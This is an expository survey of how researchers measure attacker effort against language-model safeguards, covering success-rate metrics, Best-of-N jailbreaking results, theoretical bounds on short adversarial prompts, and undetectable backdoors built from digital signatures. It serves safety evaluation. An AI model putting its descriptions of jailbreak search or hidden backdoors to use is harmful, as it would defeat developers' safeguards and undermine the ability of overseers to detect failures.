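# Attacker effort as a measure of how exposed an AI model is to jailbreaks

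## What attacker effort measures and why it is used

The developer of a large language model trains it to refuse certain requests, such as one for help with building a biological weapon. The developer usually also filters inputs and outputs, monitors for suspicious use, and bans accounts. Together, these measures are the model's safeguards. A violation is an output that the developer has tried to prevent, and a jailbreak is an input, or a method of building inputs, that produces a violation despite the safeguards.

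Some jailbreaks work for a single request, but a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe. Studies set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires success on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Davies works, requires in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the answers be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

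Developers, or outsiders working with them, find many of these methods through red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A good red team nearly always succeeds. By December 2025, Davies's team had jailbroken every model it had tried, so whether it succeeded could not be used to rank those models. Checking every input is also impossible because there are far too many. Researchers instead measure attacker effort, meaning the resources an attacker uses before the first success.

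The more common statistic, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. It reveals little about effort, because a success counts the same whether the attack took one query or its whole budget (*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, 2026). *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article, where one complies at once and the other on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten tries, both score 100%. Writing the rate as ASR@N, where N is the number of tries allowed per request, at least records the budget.

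### Four units of effort

The query, one message sent to the model, is the easiest unit to count. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses it to define Budget@τ, the predicted number of tries per request needed for ASR@N to reach a chosen level τ. Two attacks with nearly the same success rate on the first try can need very different numbers of tries to reach 90%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* adjusts the success rate by discounting each success according to the number of extra queries it took. Both measures omit the work of preparing a query. A query counts as one whether the attacker wrote it in a minute or spent hours of computing time refining it on a different model.

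FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure that computing work. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the standard approximation that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens (word fragments), so a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 1.4 trillion FLOPs on 100 tokens. A backward pass, the calculation that guides some attacks towards better inputs, adds about twice as many FLOPs again. One step of the most compute-intensive attack in their study runs 128 candidate inputs through the model and adds a backward pass, while one step of the least intensive runs a single input, yet both steps count the same when effort is measured in queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues also favour FLOPs because they do not depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy, machine time or dollars. FLOPs do not measure human effort, however, and someone who spends a week thinking up a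 one-line trick uses almost no computing power. Outsiders can also only estimate the FLOPs for a commercial model whose size is secret.

Effort can be measured in money, which covers both machines and labour and is the unit an attacker would actually budget in. Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak would cost about $58 for the weakest model they tested in July 2026, assuming the attacker already had their toolkit. Such estimates go out of date quickly as computing gets cheaper. They also leave out whatever an attacker cannot easily buy, such as patience or a willingness to risk arrest.

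Expert hours come closer to measuring ingenuity. UK AISI uses them, and reported a rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Davies himself describes time to attack as a "pretty rough metric". It counts only the time spent during the test, so it leaves out years of practice, tools the team had already built and tricks that others had published. The time also depends heavily on who is attacking, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

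In any of these units, the figure depends on the attacker's method. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the method in advance and does not change it in response to the target's answers. In an adaptive attack, they design or adjust it against the particular defence under test, and may succeed with much less effort than a static test suggests. Some tests end without a successful attack. Statisticians call such a result censored, and it gives only a lower bound on the effort needed. Timm and colleagues report two of their four models this way, with a "greater than" sign before the dollar figure. The bound applies to an attacker who follows their method, and someone with a better method might pay less.

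### Counting entry points

Software engineers faced a similar problem earlier. The attack surface of a system consists of all the inputs and channels through which someone can make it fail. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its known bugs to judge whether one version was more secure than another. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, made the idea precise with a model that has three kinds of resource: methods, which are the functions an outsider can call; channels, such as network connections; and data items, such as files or cookies that the program reads after an attacker may have written to them. The surface includes only resources that an attacker can use to cause damage, and some contribute more than others. For example, an open channel that leads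 to administrator powers counts for more than one that gives little access. Manadhata and Wing (2011) later presented the approach in a leading software engineering journal, in *An Attack Surface Metric*.

The method suits ordinary software because an engineer can list the openings and reduce the total by closing one. A language model also has openings, which Timm and colleagues group into five layers of input: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the earlier conversation, the user's message, the tools and their results, and follow-up messages. They tested four models with attacks built from these layers and found many universal jailbreaks in two models and none in the other two. Counting layers would hardly distinguish the four models.

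Models with the same opening differ in how they respond to the text that arrives through it, and nobody can list all the possible texts. Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them under fairly strict rules to produce more than 100 million distinct variants. Counting openings is still useful when a developer connects a model to email or the web, since each connection is another place hostile text can come from, but the count doesn't measure how much of that text would work.

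### The work factor in cryptography

Ciphers present the same difficulty, since an attacker can in principle try every key, and cryptographers responded by measuring the effort this takes. In a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed a principle from physical security, that the effort needed to get round a mechanism, called the work factor, should be compared with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who must type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, needs up to 53 days. A computer that tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second, so whether the password is good enough depends on the attacker's resources.

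Cryptographers now usually state the work factor as an exponent. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a system that takes 2ᴺ operations to break has a *security strength* of N bits. In *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys*, Orman and Hoffman (2004) told designers to estimate the minimum number of operations an attacker would need. They cited a 1996 recommendation of 90 bits, to which designers should add about two thirds of a bit every year.

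Usually nobody knows the minimum effort needed to break a system. Crypto++'s *Security Level* explains that the accepted level rests on the best known attack. For the cipher AES, that attack is hardly better than guessing keys, but mathematicians have found a much faster method for RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so RSA keys have to be longer. A new attack can suddenly lower a system's work factor without any change to the system. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed", but years of use had not revealed them. The same statement describes the field's normal practice, in which systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and the discovery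 shows that such trust can be provisional.

Ehghaghi and colleagues explicitly use the work factor as their model for jailbreaks. The analogy is helpful but weaker than it looks. One can calculate a work factor when the attacker has to try keys from a set of known size. But attackers can defeat many protection mechanisms in other ways, such as by finding an error in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long such a search would take. Jailbreaking is a search of this kind, because a model's refusals do not rest on a key of known length or a well-studied mathematical problem. The effort measured for a jailbreak is therefore only an upper bound on the effort required, since an easier attack may exist.

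### Share, cost and the price of giving up

People who discuss these figures often confuse three quantities. The first is the failure rate p, the probability that an input drawn at random from a stated source produces a violation. The second is the effort needed to find a failing input, which depends on the search method as well as on p. The third is the level of effort at which an attacker gives up, which depends on what a success is worth to them.

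Suppose that a model fails on a share p of inputs, and that p is 1 in 10,000. An attacker who draws inputs at random needs 1/p = 10,000 draws on average to find a failure. The chance of seeing no failure in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, so about 37% of such attackers would still have found no failure after 10,000 draws, and a 95% chance of success takes about 30,000. Now suppose that all the failures are in one region, which makes up a thousandth of the inputs, and that the model fails on one in ten inputs there. The overall share is still 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who knows to draw from that region needs only about ten draws on average.

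At one cent a query, the random search costs about $100 on average and the informed one about ten cents. An attacker who values a success at $20 would run only the informed search. A defender can therefore stop some attackers by making the search more expensive, even without removing any failures, and Ehghaghi and colleagues regard this as the proper goal of defence. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker who fails against one model can try another, so attackers may spend no more on any model than it costs to jailbreak the cheapest one of similar ability.

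The effective attack surface is the part of the attack surface that an attacker with a stated budget, access and method would be likely to find. With 100 queries, the random searcher in the example has about a 1% chance of finding anything, while the informed one should find about ten failures. Real tests show a similar but smaller gap. In tests by Timm and colleagues against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations of their techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of 500 combinations that experts chose from the same pool.

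### Does a trained model inherit the attacker's advantage?

The difference between random and directed search is central to an older dispute about AI. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, observed that good security professionals cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the phrase "security mindset" in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). The dialogue starts with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, they are only 10⁻²³⁰⁰ of the total, and a computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the program might still find one. Yudkowsky argues that the danger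 comes from optimisation, whether or not it is malicious, because any process that selects for strange states can reach ones that the designers never imagined.

Yudkowsky also doubts that piling up defences helps much. If a programmer encrypts a file of passwords and hides seven keys in seven places, a flaw that lets an attacker read the disk may yield all seven, so the extra keys do not multiply the attacker's work. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check but cannot reverse, so that the disk holds no passwords to steal. A language model that contains dangerous knowledge behind trained refusals looks more like the hidden keys than the hash. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky adds that the builders of a really new kind of system have no established practice to copy.

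The alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that machine learning does not behave like computer security. Swapping neighbouring layers of a trained network does little damage, whereas swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it, and larger models tend to be more robust. Pope's main point is that attackers adapt to a defence, but the training process does not adapt in order to defeat a training technique. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will therefore soon block almost none, while a technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time is close to a solution.

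Pope concedes that users do attack released models, and that ChatGPT's training "quickly fails against a clever prompter". He and Yudkowsky largely agree about jailbreaks, but disagree about what they imply for alignment, the attempt to give a model good values. Pope holds that the pressure comes from the user, since a model does not try to jailbreak itself. He also argues that good values cannot require perfect robustness, because no human has it and enough pain or hunger would make anyone act badly. Yudkowsky's answer, in effect, is that a capable system runs searches of its own, and that nobody should build one that does harm whenever such a search succeeds. The argument has continued since, with Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complaining in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares offers theory and parables in place of evidence.

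Neither Yudkowsky nor Pope put numbers on attacker effort, but their positions suggest different expectations. On Yudkowsky's view, directed search should continue to take far less effort than random search even as models improve. A new defence should work until somebody builds a search aimed at it, and combining several safeguards should add less protection than their separate strengths suggest. On Pope's view, training against known failures should also remove many unknown ones, so attacker effort should rise with better training and perhaps with model size, even for methods the developer had not seen. Frequent violations in ordinary use, when nobody is looking for them, would be strong evidence against Pope's view, while jailbreaks that determined users find with little effort would be weak evidence. If a red team uses its whole budget and finds nothing, the result is especially hard to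 interpret, because Pope could attribute it to a shortage of failures and Yudkowsky to a poor search.

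## Theory: how rare failures can be and still be easy, or hard, to find

Mathematical work on classifiers and language models helps explain why a red team finding no failures is hard to interpret. The number of failures, and even the share of inputs that fail, is a poor guide to how much effort it takes to find one.

The number of adversarial prompts is a less useful measure than the share of inputs that fail. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many. If there were finitely many, one would be at least as long as all the others. Padding it with an unrelated request, which the system then ignores, would give a longer prompt that still works, which is a contradiction. Most of these prompts are also obscure, in the sense that no short program outputs them, because there are only finitely many short programs. Neither result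 makes the first prompt any harder to find. The share of failing inputs is at least finite, but how it relates to attacker effort depends on where the failures are.

### Rare failures can lie close to almost every input

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Even when an image classifier rarely errs on ordinary pictures, most pictures have an adversarial example very close to them. To find out why, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task simple enough to analyse exactly, which they describe in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a neural network has to predict which.

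After training on 50 million points, their network classified 20 million fresh random points without error. The researchers then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved along it in whatever direction most increased the network's error. They found misclassified points an average of 0.18 from their starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

The explanation lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. Whichever direction one calls north, nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator. A polar cap that covers even a tiny share of the surface has to reach down almost to that band, which puts it close to nearly every point. A cap is also the best case for the defender, because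 any other failing region of the same size is at least as close to the other points on average. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to bound the average distance d from a random point to the nearest failure, whatever the model. For large n the bound is roughly

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the share of the sphere on which the model fails, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

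If a failing set covers one millionth of a unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, a typical point on the sphere is at most about 0.05 from a failure, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. The 0.05 is 4.75 divided by 100, the square root of the dimension, because one millionth of a normal distribution lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the defender shrinks the failing set by another factor of a million, the 4.75 rises only to about 7.03 and the distance to about 0.07. An attacker who draws points at random then needs a million times as many draws, but one who can move towards a failure has only about 50% farther to go.

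The bound concerns distance, and a nearby failure can still be hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. Their own search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, but they did not take that as proof that none existed. The bound also assumes that some failures exist. A simpler network, trained on the same 50 million points, learned a boundary with no errors. When the researchers trained it on only a million points, it had errors but still made no mistakes on 20 million random tests. They knew the errors existed because they could read the simpler network's boundary directly from its coefficients, which nobody can do with a language model.

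Other researchers found the same effect in spaces closer to real data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved similar bounds for a cube, which suits images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and for attacks that change only a few pixels. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every space with concentration of measure, where any set that fills half the space is close to nearly every point in it.

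In one of their cases, which looks a little like text, each input is a string of n independent symbols, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. If the failing share is not too small, an attacker can turn almost any string into a failure by changing on the order of √n symbols. For strings of 1,000 symbols and a failing share of one in a million, a standard inequality implies that at least half of all strings are within 121 changes of a failure. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) give search methods that an attacker can use to find the failures in spaces of this kind, with a running time that grows only as a power of the input length.

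### Why text may not behave like a sphere

Words in a prompt are not independent, and real prompts make up a minute part of all possible strings. This matters because the bounds weaken when data crowd into a small region. In the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, take a class of inputs to which the classifier assigns no more than half the sphere. The share of that class that is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of being so is at least

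1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.05, the formula covers all but about two points in a million if V is 1. If V is a million, the result is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) supplies a kind of converse, with a proof that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class packs most of its probability into a small volume.

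Experiments on images also suggest that the data matter more than the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues compared handwritten digits, enlarged to 3,136 pixels, with small colour photographs described by 3,072 numbers. The classifier for photographs was far easier to fool, which they attribute to the photographs' greater variety. For digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary trained network that erred on 0.7% of images had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometrically, the network's failures could have been about five times as far away, so something in the training must have put them closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not by itself explain practical adversarial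 examples.

Text also differs from images in that an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a token by a small amount, so there is no smooth slope to follow. Counting changed tokens is also a poor measure of closeness, because changing 121 tokens in 1,000 could turn a request into nonsense, and adding a single "not" can reverse its meaning. And a jailbreaker doesn't need to stay near any particular prompt, as long as the model still answers the harmful request. The sphere is best read as a warning that a guided search may easily find failures too rare for any random test to reveal. Experiments are needed to tell whether this is true of a given language model.

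### How a short prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about text by a different route. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is the probability that unprompted text comes from the ill-behaved source. Safety training can make α very small, but a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues like whichever source was more likely to have produced the text so far. If the prompt consists of sentences that are much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the weight of P₋ grows with every sentence.

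To turn this into a bound, Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They assume that the average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two sources stay distinguishable. However long the text from P₋ already is, the next sentence from P₋ must favour P₋ over P₊ by a log-likelihood ratio of more than β on average, which multiplies the odds by a factor of about e^β. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of

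(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. If α is about one in 500 million, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making α a million times smaller adds 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Meta's LLaMA models that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With the same ε, these ranges imply prompts of roughly one to seven sentences.

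They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to behave well. They fine-tuned a copy to display a bad trait, sampled sentences from the copy, and fed them to the original. The original's behaviour shifted after about three sentences, close to the length the theory predicted. Adding a standing instruction to behave well delayed the shift by about one sentence. The theory also covers a developer who samples many answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one. If the developer chooses from N answers, the attacker needs an extra (log N)/β sentences, or about 0.7 of a sentence for a thousand answers when β is 10.

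The theorem depends mostly on the assumption about β, which requires the two parts of the mixture to stay distinguishable after any amount of text. Any model can be written as a mixture, since any probability distribution can be split in many ways, but this requirement may not hold. If the difference fades as the text grows, the logarithmic bound no longer holds and the prompt may have to be much longer. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the true components from a real model, so their values for α and β come from fine-tuned stand-ins. The theorem also does not cover a separate filter that checks the model's answers before the user sees them.

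The bound also applies only to the next sentence. One sentence is enough for an insult, but usable help with a weapon takes pages of accurate text. The traits tested in the experiments were attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring whole paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values of α and β.

The most serious objection to applying the theorem to attacker effort is that it bounds the length of a prompt but not the work needed to find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three sentences of twenty tokens each could form about 10²⁸² different strings. An attacker who can sample from P₋ will find a working prompt almost at once, because most samples that are long enough work. Someone with a downloadable model can approximate P₋ by fine-tuning a copy, as the researchers did, but a user of a commercial chatbot usually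 cannot.

The theory is relevant to the dispute between Pope and Yudkowsky. Pope's view suggests that better training should make jailbreaks harder, and in this model it does if it lowers α without changing β. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in Llama after safety training than before. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to elicit with the right text. Tests of only two behaviours are weak evidence for a general claim, but the result shows how violations could become much rarer in ordinary use while attacker effort hardly changed.

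### Failures that no efficient search will find

The opposite case is a model with failures everywhere that no outsider can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone can build one. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier that contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that works with a secret key the firm keeps. The firm can use the key to alter a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

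The construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The firm adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats part of every input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the altered classifier gives whatever answer the firm wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, even with access to the altered classifier's code. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

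With a signature scheme of 128-bit strength, the best known search would take about 2¹²⁸ operations, while the key holder would need a fraction of a second. An outside red team could spend any realistic budget on such a model, find nothing, and report a very high lower bound on effort. That bound would be correct for the red team but would not apply to the firm, which holds the key.

An inspector who reads the code might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built another backdoor, for a simple type of network with randomly chosen first-layer weights, by tampering only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with full access to the weights and the training data. Certified bounds are proofs that a model has no failures near a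 given input. An efficient method that certified honest networks of this type would therefore also certify the backdoored ones, which do have such failures. The firm triggers this backdoor by adding the key itself to an input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the key and use it on any other input, which isn't possible with the signature version.

Both results show only that somebody can plant such a backdoor on purpose. They do not show that ordinary training produces such failures or that any released language model contains one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that learning from examples could produce them. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model learns to recognise a secret trigger from those labels, a defender with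 equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the rule for the triggers whenever the backdoor worked, and the backdoor failed when the rule was too hard to learn. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a red team that has found nothing has none. The proof also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, or accidental failures.

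According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), defence against a backdoor with a randomly chosen trigger is impossible for types of model rich enough to hide the workings of their own code. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) extends the idea to prompts. If someone builds a language model that shares a secret key with an attacker, the attacker can send harmful requests that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

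Defenders can use the same mathematics. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier that accepts only inputs with a valid signature. Adversarial examples for it exist, but an attacker would have to forge a signature to use one. This would be hard to apply to a public chatbot, whose developer cannot sign in advance everything that users might want to type. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, a defender can also remove failures without finding them. Open-ended conversation may well lack that structure.

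### Effort belongs to a model and a search method together

The cryptographic examples are artificial, but effort clearly depends on the search method in ordinary models too. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the automated text attacks of the time mostly failed against chatbots because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out, they made test problems that they knew had solutions. They ran up to a million short token sequences through GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and picked next tokens that appeared only about once in a million tries. The attacks then had to find an input that produced the same token.

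The researchers built the problems so that brute force would solve all of them. Of the two attacks they tested, ARCA solved 11% and GBDA solved 3%. Letting the attacks change ten times as many tokens raised those figures only to 31% and 10%. Both attacks did worse than brute force even though they use information from inside the model to guide their choices. A tester who had tried only these attacks would have concluded that most of the problems had no solution.

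Attacking through images instead of text made even more difference. On Vicuna, a chatbot with some safety training, the two text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. Carlini and colleagues then attacked systems that accept images, including one that passes them to an unmodified copy of Vicuna. Pixels can change by small amounts, so the researchers could again follow a gradient, and their attack succeeded every time. They conjectured that better text attacks would work as well, and warned against treating the failure of existing ones as evidence of safety.

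A statement about attacker effort is therefore incomplete unless it names both the model and the search method. Repeating a request many times, where success often follows a power law, is a different kind of search from following a gradient or writing a clever prompt, and a model may resist one but yield quickly to another. Developers would most like to know the minimum effort over all methods, including those not yet invented, but a failed attack sets no lower limit on that minimum, however large its budget.

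Carlini and colleagues propose that an attack should at least pass tests like theirs before anyone relies on its failures. Such tests would expose a weak search. A red team could do something similar by planting known flaws in a copy of a model and checking how many it finds, but this covers only failures that resemble the planted ones. A team that found every planted flaw would still miss a signature backdoor, and might miss a jailbreak that depends on an idea nobody on the team has had.

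## Experiments on repeated tries: how success grows with the number of queries

An attacker can succeed by repeating the same request, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. The model may refuse nine times and then answer. Repetition takes almost no skill, and researchers can count the tries exactly. They can then plot success against the number of tries and ask whether the curve shows how many failures remain.

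Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) turned repetition into a standard attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as to its spelling and capitalization, and sends it to the model. A second model grades the answer, and the program repeats this until it gets a harmful answer or has made N tries. They ran it with up to 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. It reached 89% on GPT-4o and 52% on a version of Llama 3 with an additional defence against jailbreaks.

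With 500 tries, making random changes to the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain repetition did, depending on the model. But no particular change seemed to matter. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only 30% of the time on average. The attack had mostly succeeded by chance, so a developer who blocked every successful prompt would probably have removed very little of the risk.

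Success rose with the number of tries in a regular way, close to the power law

−log(ASR@N) = aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants for each model. When ASR is near 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures of 41% and 78% imply that b is about 0.28, and another tenfold increase in tries would then raise success only to about 88%. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

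The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off, as if more tries would not break the remaining requests. This happened because the grader wrongly marked some answers as harmful, which ended the search on those requests. After people checked the answers by hand, those requests counted as unbroken again, even though the program had stopped trying to break them.

### Why averaging over requests gives a power law

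A power law is surprising because if every request had the same chance p of success per try, the unbroken share after N tries would be (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked at the same data one request at a time and found this exponential decline for each request. The slower decline appears only in the average across requests, because the easy ones break early and the typical chance of success among the rest keeps falling.

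Schaeffer and colleagues also proved which mixtures of easy and hard requests produce a power law. Under mild conditions, the average over requests has exponent b if and only if the density of requests whose chance of success per try is p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. In other words, there must be enough very hard requests, and their number must fall at the right rate as requests get harder. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It was jailbroken on every request within the budget, so there was no such tail of hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

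*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* makes the argument concrete with a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that the chance of success per try, θ, varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1), and a small α puts many requests near zero. A request with chance θ survives N tries with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Multiplying the density by this factor only changes β to β + N, so the average over all requests is a ratio of two known constants:

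1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large N, the unbroken share therefore shrinks as N^(−α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the paper uses in a simulation, the average chance of success on one try is α/(α + β), or about 9%. The table compares this mixture with a model on which every request has the same 9% chance.

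| Tries per request | Success if all requests are equally hard | Success if difficulty follows the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

In the Beta case, about 12% of requests have a chance below 1 in 1,000 per try, and these hold the curve down. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the unbroken share by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and halving it takes 5.7 times as many tries. A smaller α means slower progress for the attacker. (One remark in the paper states the opposite, which contradicts its own formula.)

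When α is 1 or less, as it was for most of the attacks in the SABER experiments, the mean number of tries needed to break a request is infinite, because the hardest requests dominate it. Any mean a tester calculates from a finite test therefore depends on where the test stopped. The median doesn't have this problem, and in the example half the requests break within 18 tries.

There is separate evidence that the difficulty of a jailbreak depends partly on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by the number of tries each one took, and for most pairs of models the correlation between rankings was between 0.6 and 0.8.

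### Forecasting a thousand tries from a hundred

SABER can replace a long test with a short one. The researchers made 100 tries on each of the 159 HarmBench requests and estimated α. To forecast the result at N tries, they multiplied the share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries by (100/N)^α. They compared the forecasts with real results at 1,000 tries for all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

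The baseline method was off by 12.04 points. It uses the observed success rate on each request as the true chance of success, so if all 100 tries at a request fail, it predicts that further tries will never succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the baseline predicted 77% and SABER predicted 89%, while the true figure was 93%.

SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, which is the Budget@τ mentioned earlier. From 200 tries per request, it estimated that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 tries in three cases. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

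The errors are small, but nine of the twelve forecasts for 1,000 tries were too low and two were too high. The original power-law forecasts also tended to be too low for the weaker models. This pattern would make sense if the exponent grew with the number of tries instead of staying constant.

Two attacks can also have different exponents, in which case the number of tries determines which one succeeds more often. On GPT-4.1-mini, a language model trained to write jailbreaks beat random changes to spelling and capitals on the first try. The random changes were ahead by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A test with one try per request would have wrongly ranked the trained model as the greater danger.

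Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar reversal when they changed the attacks' settings. One attack led another by 32 points when each ran with its usual settings. The first attack trailed by 50 points when the researchers limited both to five answers per request, which also meant cutting one attack's five parallel searches to one.

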